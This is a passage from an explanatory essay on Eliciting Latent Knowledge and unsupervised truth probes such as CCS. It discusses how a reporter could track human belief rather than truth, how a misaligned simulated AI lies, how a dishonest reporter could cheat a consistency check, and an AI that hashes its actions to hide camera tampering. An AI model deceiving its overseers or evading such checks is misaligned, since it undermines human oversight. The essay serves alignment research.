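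The questions also have to be hard for every person the model might be simulating, including a well-informed expert. The model still has to know the answers, and nobody can check directly whether it does. The human feature must also give a probability near 50% when people don't know the answer. If people pressed to answer an obscure question mostly say "no", a feature that predicts what they would *say* will give a probability well away from 50%.

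Adding questions like these to CCS's training data would have a similar effect to the test, because the confidence term favours features whose probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. For the wire, the onlooker's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while the model's 0.98 and 0.02 give a loss of 0.0004. With enough wires in the dataset, CCS would favour the model's belief. But it would equally favour the mixed feature, or the opinion of a simulated crank who is certain about everything.

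### When the other candidate is a liar

Burns also considered the possibility that GPT-n represents "what a misaligned AI system would say". The confidence test can't distinguish this feature from the model's beliefs, because the simulated AI would know as much as GPT-n and be just as confident about hard questions. If we found both features but didn't know which was which, we could still list the questions that the misaligned AI would answer falsely, because those are the ones where the two features disagree.

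Burns hypothesized that lying has to be deliberate, so we could force the simulated AI to keep track of when it lies. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the misaligned feature than from those behind the model's belief. We could train a classifier on each set of representations and discard the feature whose classifier predicts the disagreements more accurately. He assumed that the simulated AI would not know about this plan and adapt to it, since GPT-n would be using the feature for its own predictions anyway.

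He offered this as a very rough sketch for liars, and it could give the wrong result for someone who is honestly mistaken. The onlooker doesn't realise that she is wrong about the diamond, so a simulation of her reasoning need not contain any sign of the error. But the model's own picture of the vault includes the screen in front of the camera. The disagreements might therefore be easier to predict from the representations behind the truth, and we would then discard the truth. To choose the right test, we would already have to know what kind of candidate we had.

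### How simply the model represents the truth

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, commented under Burns's post that he mostly agreed with it but thought the main question lay elsewhere. In his view, methods without labels work well when the model represents truth simply enough. Training on human labels works under nearly the same condition, as long as it includes a regulariser (a penalty on certain kinds of solution, such as complicated ones). If a linear probe can read off the truth, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, which require the reporter to work out for itself what would convince a person, so methods with or without labels should both favour the honest answer when it is simple enough.

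For the same reason, Christiano did not think other truth-like features would be a big problem if the truth had a very simple representation. A linear probe is far simpler than a procedure for calculating answers that look true, and he expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything short of such a procedure.

This reply seems unjustified if the model has already computed what people would believe in order to predict what they will write. If its activations record the result along one direction, a linear probe for human belief is exactly as simple as one for the truth. In GPT-J, one of the models in Roger's experiments, either probe would have 4,096 weights and a constant, because the layer in question has 4,096 activations. Stricter checks that preserve belief would not separate the two probes either. Burns wrote in the same exchange that he suspected existing models represent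 the truth of what a human would say in a roughly linear way.

Burns and Christiano agreed that whether future models will represent truth simply is an open empirical question, and both leaned towards yes. Christiano framed it as whether "report the truth" is simpler than "use what you know to minimise the loss". He gave this better than even odds, at least for some time after models pass human level, and thought something rather crazy would have to happen for all of Burns's approaches to fail. Burns put the probability at about 75–80% and guessed that Christiano might be at 60%. Most of Burns's confidence came from a qualification in his hypothesis: if GPT-n did not represent truth this way by default, changing the prompt or the training would easily make it do so.

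Christiano's main worry was that a model might understand something without connecting it to sentences. He wanted to see these methods work on systems such as Go programs, which have not been trained on a large number of true statements in English, and Burns said he was working on this. Christiano was also more tentative about the CCS results. He was not surprised that a model contains clean features close to what it is about to output, so he was more interested in how far CCS beats direct questioning. He said CCS closes about half of the gap between direct questioning and a probe trained on labels, but the figure is closer to a quarter on the averages in the CCS paper. He also pointed out that the comparison is hard to interpret, because labels also teach a probe what the task is.

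Christiano and Burns differed most about the role of people. Christiano thought it would be strictly better to use whatever labels are available, but that anyone who *needs* them for good performance should probably assume the probe is overfitting. Burns said he aimed to combine enough unsupervised properties that only the truth has all of them, and he did not think human oversight would help much with that.

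### Penalising the human simulator

If the honest reporter is simpler than the dishonest one, a penalty on complexity should be enough to select it. Christiano and colleagues had examined this idea a year earlier, along with penalties on other things that a human simulator might need more of. In each case the reporter minimises

(loss on the labelled questions) + λ × (penalty),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since the direct translator and the human simulator tie on perfectly labelled questions, whichever has the smaller penalty wins. For each penalty they looked for a counterexample, meaning a conceivable predictor and dataset for which the human simulator would still come out ahead. A counterexample of this kind shows that the penalty is not guaranteed to work. It says little about how often it would fail in practice.

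Penalizing complexity could favor a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, including how its concepts relate to each other and how to draw inferences from it, while the translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. We could even train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, so that the translator would need only a few concepts while the simulator would still need the person's entire model. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, is one way to apply such a penalty.

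The onlooker's model has a fixed size, but the predictor's can grow. Suppose the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields. With each further layer, the translator needs a longer definition of "a person is in the room", but simulating the onlooker is no more complex than before. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulation.

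Christiano and colleagues made this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and think in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally. A translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up a D. If that pattern had a million cells, the translator would have to store all of them, while the people's rule for how a D behaves would be hardly any longer.

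The comparison is even less favourable to truth when the predictor already models people, as a language model does, because a simulator could reuse that part of the network. Christiano and colleagues expected such reuse in practice, but left it out of their counterexamples because the simulator can be selected without it.

A limit on computation time might favour the translator over the human simulator. The human simulator has to run the person's whole process of inference to answer even one question, while the translator can look up the result of an inference that the predictor has already made. The translator's advantage might increase as the predictor grows, since there would be more completed inferences to reuse.

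But with a predictor of 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer one question. If the person's inferences are easy, the simulator's computation stays fixed as the predictor grows, and eventually it is less than the translator's. Some inferences are very hard, and a person can't work out the contents of an encrypted message just by looking at it. But the translator may be unable to answer such a question either, and then the question gives it no advantage. The penalty only works if the training set includes questions that take a lot of computation to answer by simulating a person but little to answer by looking up what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that somebody might construct such a dataset, and considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

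**Dependence on late variables.** The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The translator can use variables from earlier in the computation, such as the position of the diamond. We could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, plus its own computation. Counting both prevents a reporter from avoiding the penalty by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips an hour after the theft. The translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator also needs the predicted footage of the rip, because the earlier footage doesn't show whether the onlooker will find out.

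In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a more careful thief tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, the onlooker is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still take it. A reporter can save time by answering "Yes" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe or that the onlooker will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter will then miss the kind of theft we wanted it to catch.

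The translator works like a dictionary for one language. It might detect the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a check that would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers, alongside the penalties on complexity or time. This number is impossible to count, so they proposed estimating it by how easily an optimiser can find a simpler predictor that fits the reporter. The penalty also makes sense because a good dictionary between the human's model and the predictor's contains a lot of information about the predictor, so its parameters help to describe both.

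A human simulator can get around this by memorising what its predictor looks like. Before each answer it makes a random spot check, and if the predictor is not the expected one, it outputs nonsense. It then works with only one predictor, so it gets the best possible score on this penalty, and the spot checks take very little computation. Memorising the predictor takes few parameters if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor based on low-level physics, for example, could have an enormous number of variables that all follow the same few laws. It could then be memorised with few parameters even though translating it would take a lot of computation. However, the predictor also has to describe the initial state of the world, including the people in it, which is not simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would be enough to make the penalty work, but did not consider the question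 settled.

They then considered a penalty on inconsistencies across different inputs, and hoped that combining several penalties would work better than any one alone. They had initially thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favors the direct translator. By the end of the report, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano estimated a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case.

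### What would settle the choice

Burns and Christiano both accept that a search for consistent verdicts can find something other than the model's belief. Neither relies on agreement between wordings to choose between that belief and a well-behaved prediction of human belief. Burns makes the final choice using an assumption about what people don't know, or about how liars work, while Christiano relies on the truth having the simpler representation. The penalties in the ELK report depend on a reporter's size, its running time, which variables it reads and how many predictors it fits. These properties concern how a reporter reaches its verdicts or how sure it is, and two reporters can differ in them even if their verdicts are equally consistent.

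This does not refute Burns, who never relied on agreement alone and described CCS as one possible component of a larger scheme. But the assumption that is supposed to supply the last bit of information needs its own test, on questions where the truth and human belief differ. A low CCS loss, or a probe that passes another round of paraphrases, is no evidence for that assumption. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is only a partial substitute for such a test. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later project that Burns co-authored, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that their label-free method is competitive with training on human labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Success there is evidence against the explanation that the method merely finds what most people would say, but not against the explanation that it finds what a well-informed person would say, because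 well-informed people wrote the answer key.

Other researchers have looked for the deciding information in the structure of the network. Varma, presenting the work of Farquhar and colleagues, suggested going beyond consistency by using interpretability research to find out whether models represent truth with a different structure from other features that pass the same checks. Christiano and colleagues had a similar idea, and it was probably the approach that excited them most. The direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor's own variables do, whereas the human simulator's answers fit together because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent. If we could trace *why* a reporter is consistent, we might be able to prefer the translator on that basis. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet have a good account of what a reason is or exactly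 how to use one.

A commenter on Burns's post suggested getting the last bit from consistency itself, by checking which candidate better follows rules of logic such as modus ponens. This assumes that a superhuman model's beliefs would be more coherent than the human beliefs it predicts. The check would work only if people's beliefs break these rules often enough and the model's predictions reproduce those violations.

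## Whether a person's beliefs really survive every truth-preserving change

A logical test can distinguish truth from predicted belief only if people's judgments sometimes break rules that the truth obeys, and they do. A test cannot separate the two when the change it uses preserves both, but many changes preserve a statement's truth while altering whether somebody believes it. The claim that whatever preserves truth also preserves belief is therefore false if taken literally. How much this helps a search for truth depends on which person the model simulates and who can confirm that the original and changed statements are equivalent.

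### Two names for one planet

Gottlob Frege gave the classic case in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). Somebody who doesn't know that the evening star is the morning star can accept a sentence about one and reject the same sentence about the other. Both are the planet Venus, and philosophers now usually call them Hesperus and Phosphorus. "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" must therefore have the same truth value, but an observer who thinks Phosphorus is a star will accept only the first. Philosophers call belief opaque because replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether a person believes the sentence.

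The same thing can happen in the vault. Suppose the insurer lists the diamond as item 212 and the onlooker has never seen the list. She is sure the diamond is on the pedestal, but she doesn't know whether item 212 is. Changing the name preserves the truth but alters her verdict, so the renamed version is a symmetry-breaking view. A probe that tracked her beliefs would do worse on that view than a probe that tracked the truth.

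Even synonyms can have this effect, as Benson Mates argued in *Synonymity* (1950). Alonzo Church later discussed the argument using "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days". One could doubt that whoever believes a job will take a fortnight believes it will take fourteen days, perhaps after meeting somebody who thinks a fortnight is ten days, but nobody doubts that whoever believes it will take a fortnight believes it will take a fortnight. Church replied that such doubts are really about words. That may defend the theory of synonyms, but it makes little difference to a probe, because the probe's inputs come from sentences and a person who misunderstands a word will judge the sentence differently.

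People also fail to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka modelled a person as believing whatever is true in every situation that her beliefs leave open. Logically equivalent statements are true in exactly the same situations, so the person in the model believes both or neither. She also believes every theorem, however long its proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. No actual person has it; an accountant, for example, can accept every entry in a column and still get the total wrong.

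### Saved or left to die

Wording can change people's answers even when they have all the relevant knowledge. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. In one version, 152 students read about a coming disease that would kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose A.

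Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, although it leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead under both descriptions.

This is strong evidence that wording affects choices, but weaker evidence that it affects beliefs. The students chose between programmes rather than judging whether a statement was true. If asked, most would presumably have agreed both that 200 people would live and that 400 would die. Their verdict changed on something like "the certain programme is better", and it isn't clear that this has a truth value for a probe to find. David Mandel's *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) also argues that many respondents read "200 people will be saved"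 as "at least 200", in which case the two wordings didn't mean the same thing to them.

However, noticing the equivalence doesn't always remove the effect. Kahneman and Tversky reported in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) that it persisted when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. Even after rereading the problems, people typically still wanted to avoid the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to take it when they were described as lives lost.

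Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts forward, bears more directly on methods like CCS because it can break the rule for negation. Someone who agrees that the vault door is shut, and later agrees that it isn't, has given the same verdict on two statements that must have opposite truth values. A uniform tendency to agree would not help much to separate truth from belief, because it would add the same amount to every verdict and CCS's normalisation subtracts averages of this sort. Only a tendency that varied from question to question would leave a difference between truth and belief after normalisation.

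### Simulated respondents and changes of wording

A human simulator reports a prediction of what a person would believe, so human inconsistency matters only if the model predicts it. Models can predict many survey answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before residents of the Baltimore area answered them. The predicted and actual average answers had a rank correlation of 0.71. The simulated respondents' answers varied less than people's, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. The experiment did not vary the wording of the questions.

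Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, came closer to a wording test. They simulated respondents from an earlier experiment on how framing affects Americans' views of federal spending, and tested treatment effects using the experiment's four framed versions. Their method for making simulated respondents more realistic brought only partial gains on these effects. This was not a test of equivalent wordings, because a frame can give people a reason to change their minds.

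The same study also found that simulated people's answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's when the model was given only a respondent's demographic profile and politics. Opinions on climate policy and veterans' health care aren't logically linked, so this isn't direct evidence about rewordings. But if simulated people were also more consistent across rewordings, agreement checks would flag a model's predictions of belief less often than the answers of the people it describes.

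Other experiments use equivalent wordings but ask models for their own choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested choices between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios, including a disease outbreak. All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording.

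Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read up to four cards about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The fall is hard to interpret because introducing the cards also changed the prompt's format, and most of the information counted against the gamble. They also cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who compared 20 models and found that the conversational models were sensitive to the frame but the reasoning models were not.

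A model may also produce a framing effect because it has learned that people do. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found almost no effect in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt presented a disease-type problem as a routine task. The effect appeared when the prompt named the experiment, and it was larger with an invented scenario than with the textbook one. This is consistent with the model reproducing what it had learned about experimental subjects, but Bose warns that naming the experiment may itself have worked as an instruction.

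Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing questions to a yes-no format significantly altered models' answers in English, German and Polish, and concluded that the models are not well suited to simulating survey respondents. If so, models may not make the same errors as people when a question is reworded, and an invariance check could exclude a model's prediction of belief because of the model's own errors rather than because people's beliefs change with the wording.

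None of these experiments has a simulated person judge whether each of two equivalent factual statements is true. They also measure models' outputs, whereas a probe uses activations, so a model whose answers shift with the wording might still contain a prediction of belief that does not shift.

### Three people a model might simulate

The person discussed so far is an ordinary respondent, who can be inattentive and may not know that two descriptions apply to the same thing. A model could instead simulate a careful person who compares the statements, notices every equivalence her knowledge lets her see, and makes her verdicts consistent.

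Christiano and colleagues imagined a still more capable person, an onlooker who checks for every trick that a person could devise. If people could think of a hundred flaws in the vault camera's software, an ordinary onlooker might check for three and miss the one the operator used, but this onlooker would check for all hundred. Such perfect inference would take too much computation, so the reporter they describe does the best inference it can within the human model of the world. They also let that model grow as people read books, run experiments and get help from AI assistants.

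With perfect inference, this simulated person would be as logically omniscient as the agents in Hintikka's epistemic logic. A Bayes net assigns a probability to every combination of values of its variables. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it is true, so two statements that are true in the same combinations must get the same probability. With good but imperfect inference, equivalent statements can still get different probabilities when their equivalence is very hard to work out.

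The table below is an original analysis based on these definitions, not an experimental result. It assumes that the person sees the same evidence throughout and only the statement changes.

| Simulated person | Evident paraphrase | Equivalence that takes knowledge to see | Equivalence no person has noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary respondent | Usually fixed, apart from wording effects | Can change | Can change |
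| Careful person | Fixed | Fixed if she has the knowledge | Can change |
| Best inference within human concepts | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed if it follows from human concepts and is feasible to work out |

"The pedestal has the diamond on it" is an obvious paraphrase of "The diamond is on the pedestal", but a person has to know that the diamond is item 212 to see that "item 212" can replace "the diamond". For the cases in the last column, it matters why nobody has noticed the equivalence. If nobody has done the calculation, a reporter could do it, even if it would take longer than any person would spend. But the equivalence may instead depend on something missing from human science. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to any person. If that fact made a statement about voltages equivalent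 to a statement about tampering, even the best inference within human concepts could give the two statements different verdicts.

The table therefore contains many cases that could separate truth from belief. But to use one in a loss, researchers have to know that the two statements are equivalent.

### Who certifies the equivalence

To add the item 212 view to a consistency check, researchers have to know that item 212 is the diamond, so they read the insurer's list. Suppose the onlooker reads it too. She was sure that the diamond was on the pedestal, so she concludes that item 212 is there, and her two verdicts match even though both are wrong.

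The certification problem is that any justification researchers have for treating two statements as equivalent would also lead a person who learned and applied it to give both the same verdict. This is also an original analysis, although Christiano and colleagues came close to it with their "look consistent game", in which a bad reporter only has to pass checks that a human can apply. They added that success at the game depends mostly on the human model, so the effort required need not grow with the predictor.

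The view has some value because it penalises a probe that tracks the onlooker's beliefs before she has read the list. But it doesn't penalise one that tracks what she would believe afterwards, when she knows what the researchers know, and that probe is just as wrong about the diamond.

Sometimes learning of an equivalence corrects a person instead. If it links a question she gets wrong to one she can answer reliably, she may revise the wrong answer. Suppose the onlooker is also standing beside a locked glass cabinet marked "item 212" and can see the diamond inside. After reading the list, she would realise that the footage is false. But the correct answer comes from her observation of the cabinet. The equivalence only carries that answer from one question to the other, much as a correct label would.

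The certification problem has an exception. Kahneman and Tversky found with the disease problem that people can see that two descriptions are equivalent and still want to answer differently. This seems much easier with a preference between gambles than with a factual claim. Someone who accepts that item 212 is the diamond can hardly go on believing that the diamond is on the pedestal and item 212 is not, unless she forgets or doesn't think it through.

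### A theorem the onlooker has never heard of

One way around the problem might be to use a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. It could establish that two statements are equivalent without the simulated person knowing about the equivalence.

Wilson's theorem makes a good test. It states that a whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides (n − 1)! + 1, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. For n = 7, the product is 720, and 721 is 7 × 103. The mathematical library of Lean, a widely used proof checker, includes this theorem. Researchers could therefore generate as many certified pairs as they liked, by substituting different values of n into these two statements:

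- n is prime.
- n divides (n − 1)! + 1.

For example, n = 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. Both 7 and 13 are among the factors of 90!, so 90! is a multiple of 91, and dividing 90! + 1 by 91 leaves a remainder of 1. The statements "91 is prime" and "91 divides 90! + 1" are therefore both false. An ordinary respondent might give the first a probability of 0.8 and the second, which involves a number 139 digits long, 0.5. If the check squares the difference between the two probabilities, her predicted beliefs incur a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. A probe that gives both statements 0.02, because the model has worked out that they are false, incurs no penalty.

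The machine-checked pair separates the truth from this person's beliefs. It also avoids part of the certification problem, which shows that some better-informed person would pass the check but not that the model contains a prediction of what that person would believe. A model that learned to predict ordinary people may never have computed what they would say about 91 after hearing of Wilson's theorem. If it hasn't, there may be no such prediction for the probe to find.

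This solution has two problems. First, the respondent can use the proof without following it. If she trusts Lean and hears that the statements are equivalent, she can give both of them 0.8, and the penalty disappears even though she is still wrong. The more serious problem is that the model may already be able to simulate a mathematician, who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 and passes this check and every similar one she can work out. If she sees the film on the thief's screen, she will still say that the diamond is on the pedestal, and checks on her arithmetic can't reveal that mistake.

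To separate truth from belief about the diamond, researchers would need certified equivalences about diamonds, and these are scarce. Formal proofs start from axioms, which arithmetic has, but nobody has axioms that imply where a diamond is. Suppose the pedestal contains a scale, and the proposed equivalence is that the diamond is on the pedestal exactly when the scale reads 12 grams. A machine can prove this from the premises that the scale works and that nothing else weighing 12 grams could be there, but it can't prove the premises. If the thief leaves a piece of glass of the right weight, the equivalence fails, and enforcing it would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

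It is easy to prove that a purely logical rearrangement of an ordinary statement preserves its truth value. A program could turn "The diamond is on the pedestal" into an equivalent sentence with forty clauses about the door, the lights and the alarm, and prove the equivalence. An ordinary respondent would be unable to follow the longer sentence. But anyone who worked through the clauses, or had software do it for her, would return to her original opinion about the diamond, because the longer sentence contains no new information about where it is.

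Researchers might also ask a very capable model for equivalences based on physics that no person understands. These could cover the cases in the last column of the table where even the best inference within human concepts fails. But because people couldn't check the physics, they would have to trust the model to report it honestly, and ELK was supposed to answer whether they can trust its reports.

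### The premise that survives

What survives is a narrower claim about people who know as much as those who design the checks:

*If people can certify a set of equivalences and negations, then a simulated person who accepts all of them and applies them correctly will give verdicts that pass every check based on that set.*

Such a person can still be wrong about the diamond. She must give the same verdict on "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "Item 212 is on the pedestal", and the opposite verdict on their negations, but she can do this whether she calls the first two sentences true or false.

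An ordinary respondent's beliefs often do not survive every truth-preserving change, and in those cases a consistency check may be able to exclude a prediction of them. A careful person's beliefs survive such changes as far as her knowledge and attention allow. A reporter that does the best inference it can within human concepts comes closest to full consistency, because it could in principle work out any equivalence that people can understand and certify. It is an empirical question whether a trained network contains a prediction of anyone this consistent in a form that a probe can read.

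The claim also covers only relations between statements when the evidence stays the same. The careful onlooker accepts every certified equivalence and is still wrong about the diamond because of what the camera showed her. Showing her something else could change her verdict without moving the diamond, and the certification problem doesn't rule that out.

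## Changes that alter what a person would believe but not what is true

Rewording doesn't change the footage a person judges from. Other proposals change what an observer says or has seen, compare scenes in which the same trick is easier or harder to spot, or add sensors. To break the symmetry between truth and predicted belief, a view must change someone's belief about the diamond without changing where the diamond is, and these proposals are meant to do that. How much each one helps depends on whose belief it changes, since a capable model could simulate many different people.

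### The guard and the rater

Suppose a text describes the theft, including the thief's screen, and adds that a guard called Maya thinks the diamond is still on its pedestal. In a second version, the only change is that Maya thinks the diamond is gone. The theft is the same in both versions, so "The diamond is on the pedestal" is false in both. A probe that tracked Maya's opinion would classify the statement as true in the first version and false in the second, and a loss that required the same output for both would penalise the probe.

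This works only if the opinion isn't evidence. If the text left open what had happened, a guard's opinion would count for something, and a model would be right to change its own probability along with hers. Researchers would have to settle the question elsewhere in the text, or make it clear that Maya is guessing. (Farquhar and colleagues gave opinions like this to a character called Alice, to see whether label-free probes would pick them up.)

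Hiding evidence from Maya avoids the difficulty. In one version of the story she looks behind the screen, and in the other she goes home before the thief arrives. Both versions describe the theft in full, so the model has the same information about the diamond.

| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Truth | Maya's belief | Belief of a rater who reads the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya looks behind the screen | No | No | No |
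| Maya goes home before the theft | No | Yes | No |

The change rules out a probe for Maya's belief but not one for the rater's, because the rater learns about the screen from the same sentences as the model and says "No" both times. The probe for the rater's belief would fail later, on a scene whose clues the rater could read but not interpret. It is also the more worrying of the two, because developers train models on raters' judgments, and that training rewards predicting them.

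Researchers could also change the rater's belief by hiding evidence from her. Some entrants in a 2022 competition for ELK proposals suggested removing random parts of the data, so that a human simulator would have to infer whether the person had seen the decisive clue. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the competition, replied by describing a modified simulator that gives the best answer possible under uncertainty about what the person saw, given that she was confident enough for her answer to enter the training set. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's state, this modified simulator can also be much simpler than translation.

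If the simulated person has all the model's evidence, her beliefs can differ from the model's only because the model draws better conclusions from it. Christiano and colleagues considered closing this gap by having AI assistants speed up human science until people understood everything the predictor had learned. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs. They compare a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and think the second could easily take far more resources to train. With any realistic amount of resources, a reporter could therefore simulate the best-informed person those resources can produce and still miss something that only the predictor has learned.

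They also considered having people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, however it was found. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it would know how to label only the footage.

### How often belief has to change

A view that changes the right person's belief must also do so often enough, because real probes make mistakes. Suppose a truth probe is wrong on 5% of views, and its errors on the two views in a pair are independent. It disagrees with itself whenever exactly one of its verdicts is wrong, which happens on

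2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

of pairs, or 9.5%. Now take a probe that predicts the person's belief without error. It disagrees with itself only when her belief changes between the two views. If the loss counts disagreements, the belief probe loses to the truth probe only if her belief changes on more than 9.5% of pairs.

| Truth probe's error per view | Share of pairs on which belief must change |
|---|---|
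| 1% | More than 1.98% |
| 5% | More than 9.5% |
| 10% | More than 18% |
| 20% | More than 32% |

Adding ordinary paraphrases makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are designed to change belief, and the other 900 are paraphrases that never do. The truth probe gives inconsistent answers on about 95 pairs. If belief changes on all 100 designed pairs, the truth probe is slightly more consistent than the belief probe, but if it changes on only 80, the belief probe is more consistent. Researchers who want to separate truth from belief should give the designed pairs most of the weight.

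The threshold comes from comparing a noisy truth probe with a perfect belief probe. If both had independent errors of 5%, and belief changed on a share c of pairs, the belief probe would give different answers on 0.095 + 0.81c of the pairs, compared with 0.095 for the truth probe. Any change in belief would then make the truth probe the more consistent of the two. Errors that recur on both views also lower the threshold, because they don't make a probe's answers differ. A perfect belief probe is unrealistic, but a model trained mostly on human writing might well represent people's beliefs more cleanly than difficult facts.

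### Scenes that differ in how obvious the tampering is

Christiano and colleagues proposed comparing the reporter's answers across scenes. For example, two thefts might involve nearly identical actions and footage, except that in one a corner of the thief's screen sags and shows the wall behind it. The direct translator reports tampering in both scenes, while the human simulator reports it only in the one where the sagging corner reveals it. A person who sees both sets of answers might find it suspicious that the reporter mentions tampering exactly when she could have noticed it herself.

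Here the truth stays fixed only if we assume that nearly identical actions do nearly the same thing to the diamond. A prize-winning entry in the competition made this assumption explicit. In the version described by the Alignment Research Center, the thief puts the screen up in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is missing in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth, while the direct translator's answer hardly changes. The proposal penalises a reporter if its answers change a lot between scenes with similar predictor activations.

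But similar activations can represent very different states of the world. If the predictor stored its description of the vault as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely alter the list but would greatly change the facts it described. The direct translator would then be penalized for reporting that change correctly.

Some kinds of tampering may also have no obvious counterpart to compare with. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, an AI first fixes the hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that almost any change to the actions would alter. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match the hash. Changing one action therefore prevents the tampering instead of making it visible. The example is extreme, but actions in a chaotic environment could depend on each other almost as tightly.

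### A check on many scenes at once

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues turned the comparison into an algorithm that uses many scenes instead of two:

1. Choose a quantity that can be described in words, such as whether anyone tampered with the camera, and list its possible values.
2. Run the predictor on many random inputs, and have the reporter state the value each time.
3. Count the answers to get a probability distribution.
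4. Have a person rate how implausible that distribution is, and add the rating, multiplied by a constant, to the reporter's loss.

They illustrate it with an innocuous-looking action, X, which repeatedly accesses one location in memory. This can corrupt nearby locations and help take over the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering given X at 49%. The person sees X but attaches no importance to it, and puts the chance at 1%. Both put the chance that the vault really stops the thief at 1%, whether or not the camera has been tampered with.

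The diamond looks safe if the vault stops the thief or if there is tampering. Given X, the probability that it looks safe is about 50% under the predictor's model and about 2% under the person's. The human simulator combines the two models by taking the footage from the predictor and explaining it as the person would. In the half of scenes where the diamond looks safe, a real defence and tampering are equally likely explanations under the person's model, and it is very unlikely that both occurred.

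| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

(Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's figure for both at 0.5%, but that is the share among scenes where the diamond looks safe. Over all scenes with X it is half as large.)

Tampering and safety occur together far less often than they should in the simulator's answers, but they are independent in the direct translator's. A person can penalise this pattern without understanding memory corruption. She needs the reporter's answers to four yes-no questions about each scene: whether X happened, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. She can tell from the frequencies of the 16 combinations whether X makes the diamond look safe more often than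 she expected, and therefore which direction of correlation is suspicious.

This check uses the mismatch between the model that produces the footage and the model that explains it, so it detects a simulator that answers questions about each scene separately. It doesn't require any two scenes to share a truth value.

### Cheating on the consistency check

Christiano and colleagues sketched how a simulator could be built to pass the check, as one detailed way to play the "look consistent game". The simulator starts with the person's beliefs about the current scene. It then looks for features like X that would produce a suspicious correlation between two of its answers, and works out the correlation's direction. It shifts its answers the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage, and repeats this for enough features to reduce its loss.

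Even if some such strategy always exists, as they suspected, it is less clear that cheating takes less computation than answering honestly. To fake the right correlations, the simulator has to identify where the person's expectations about the footage are wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to run the huge predictor many times. That could easily take more computation than translating the predictor's state once.

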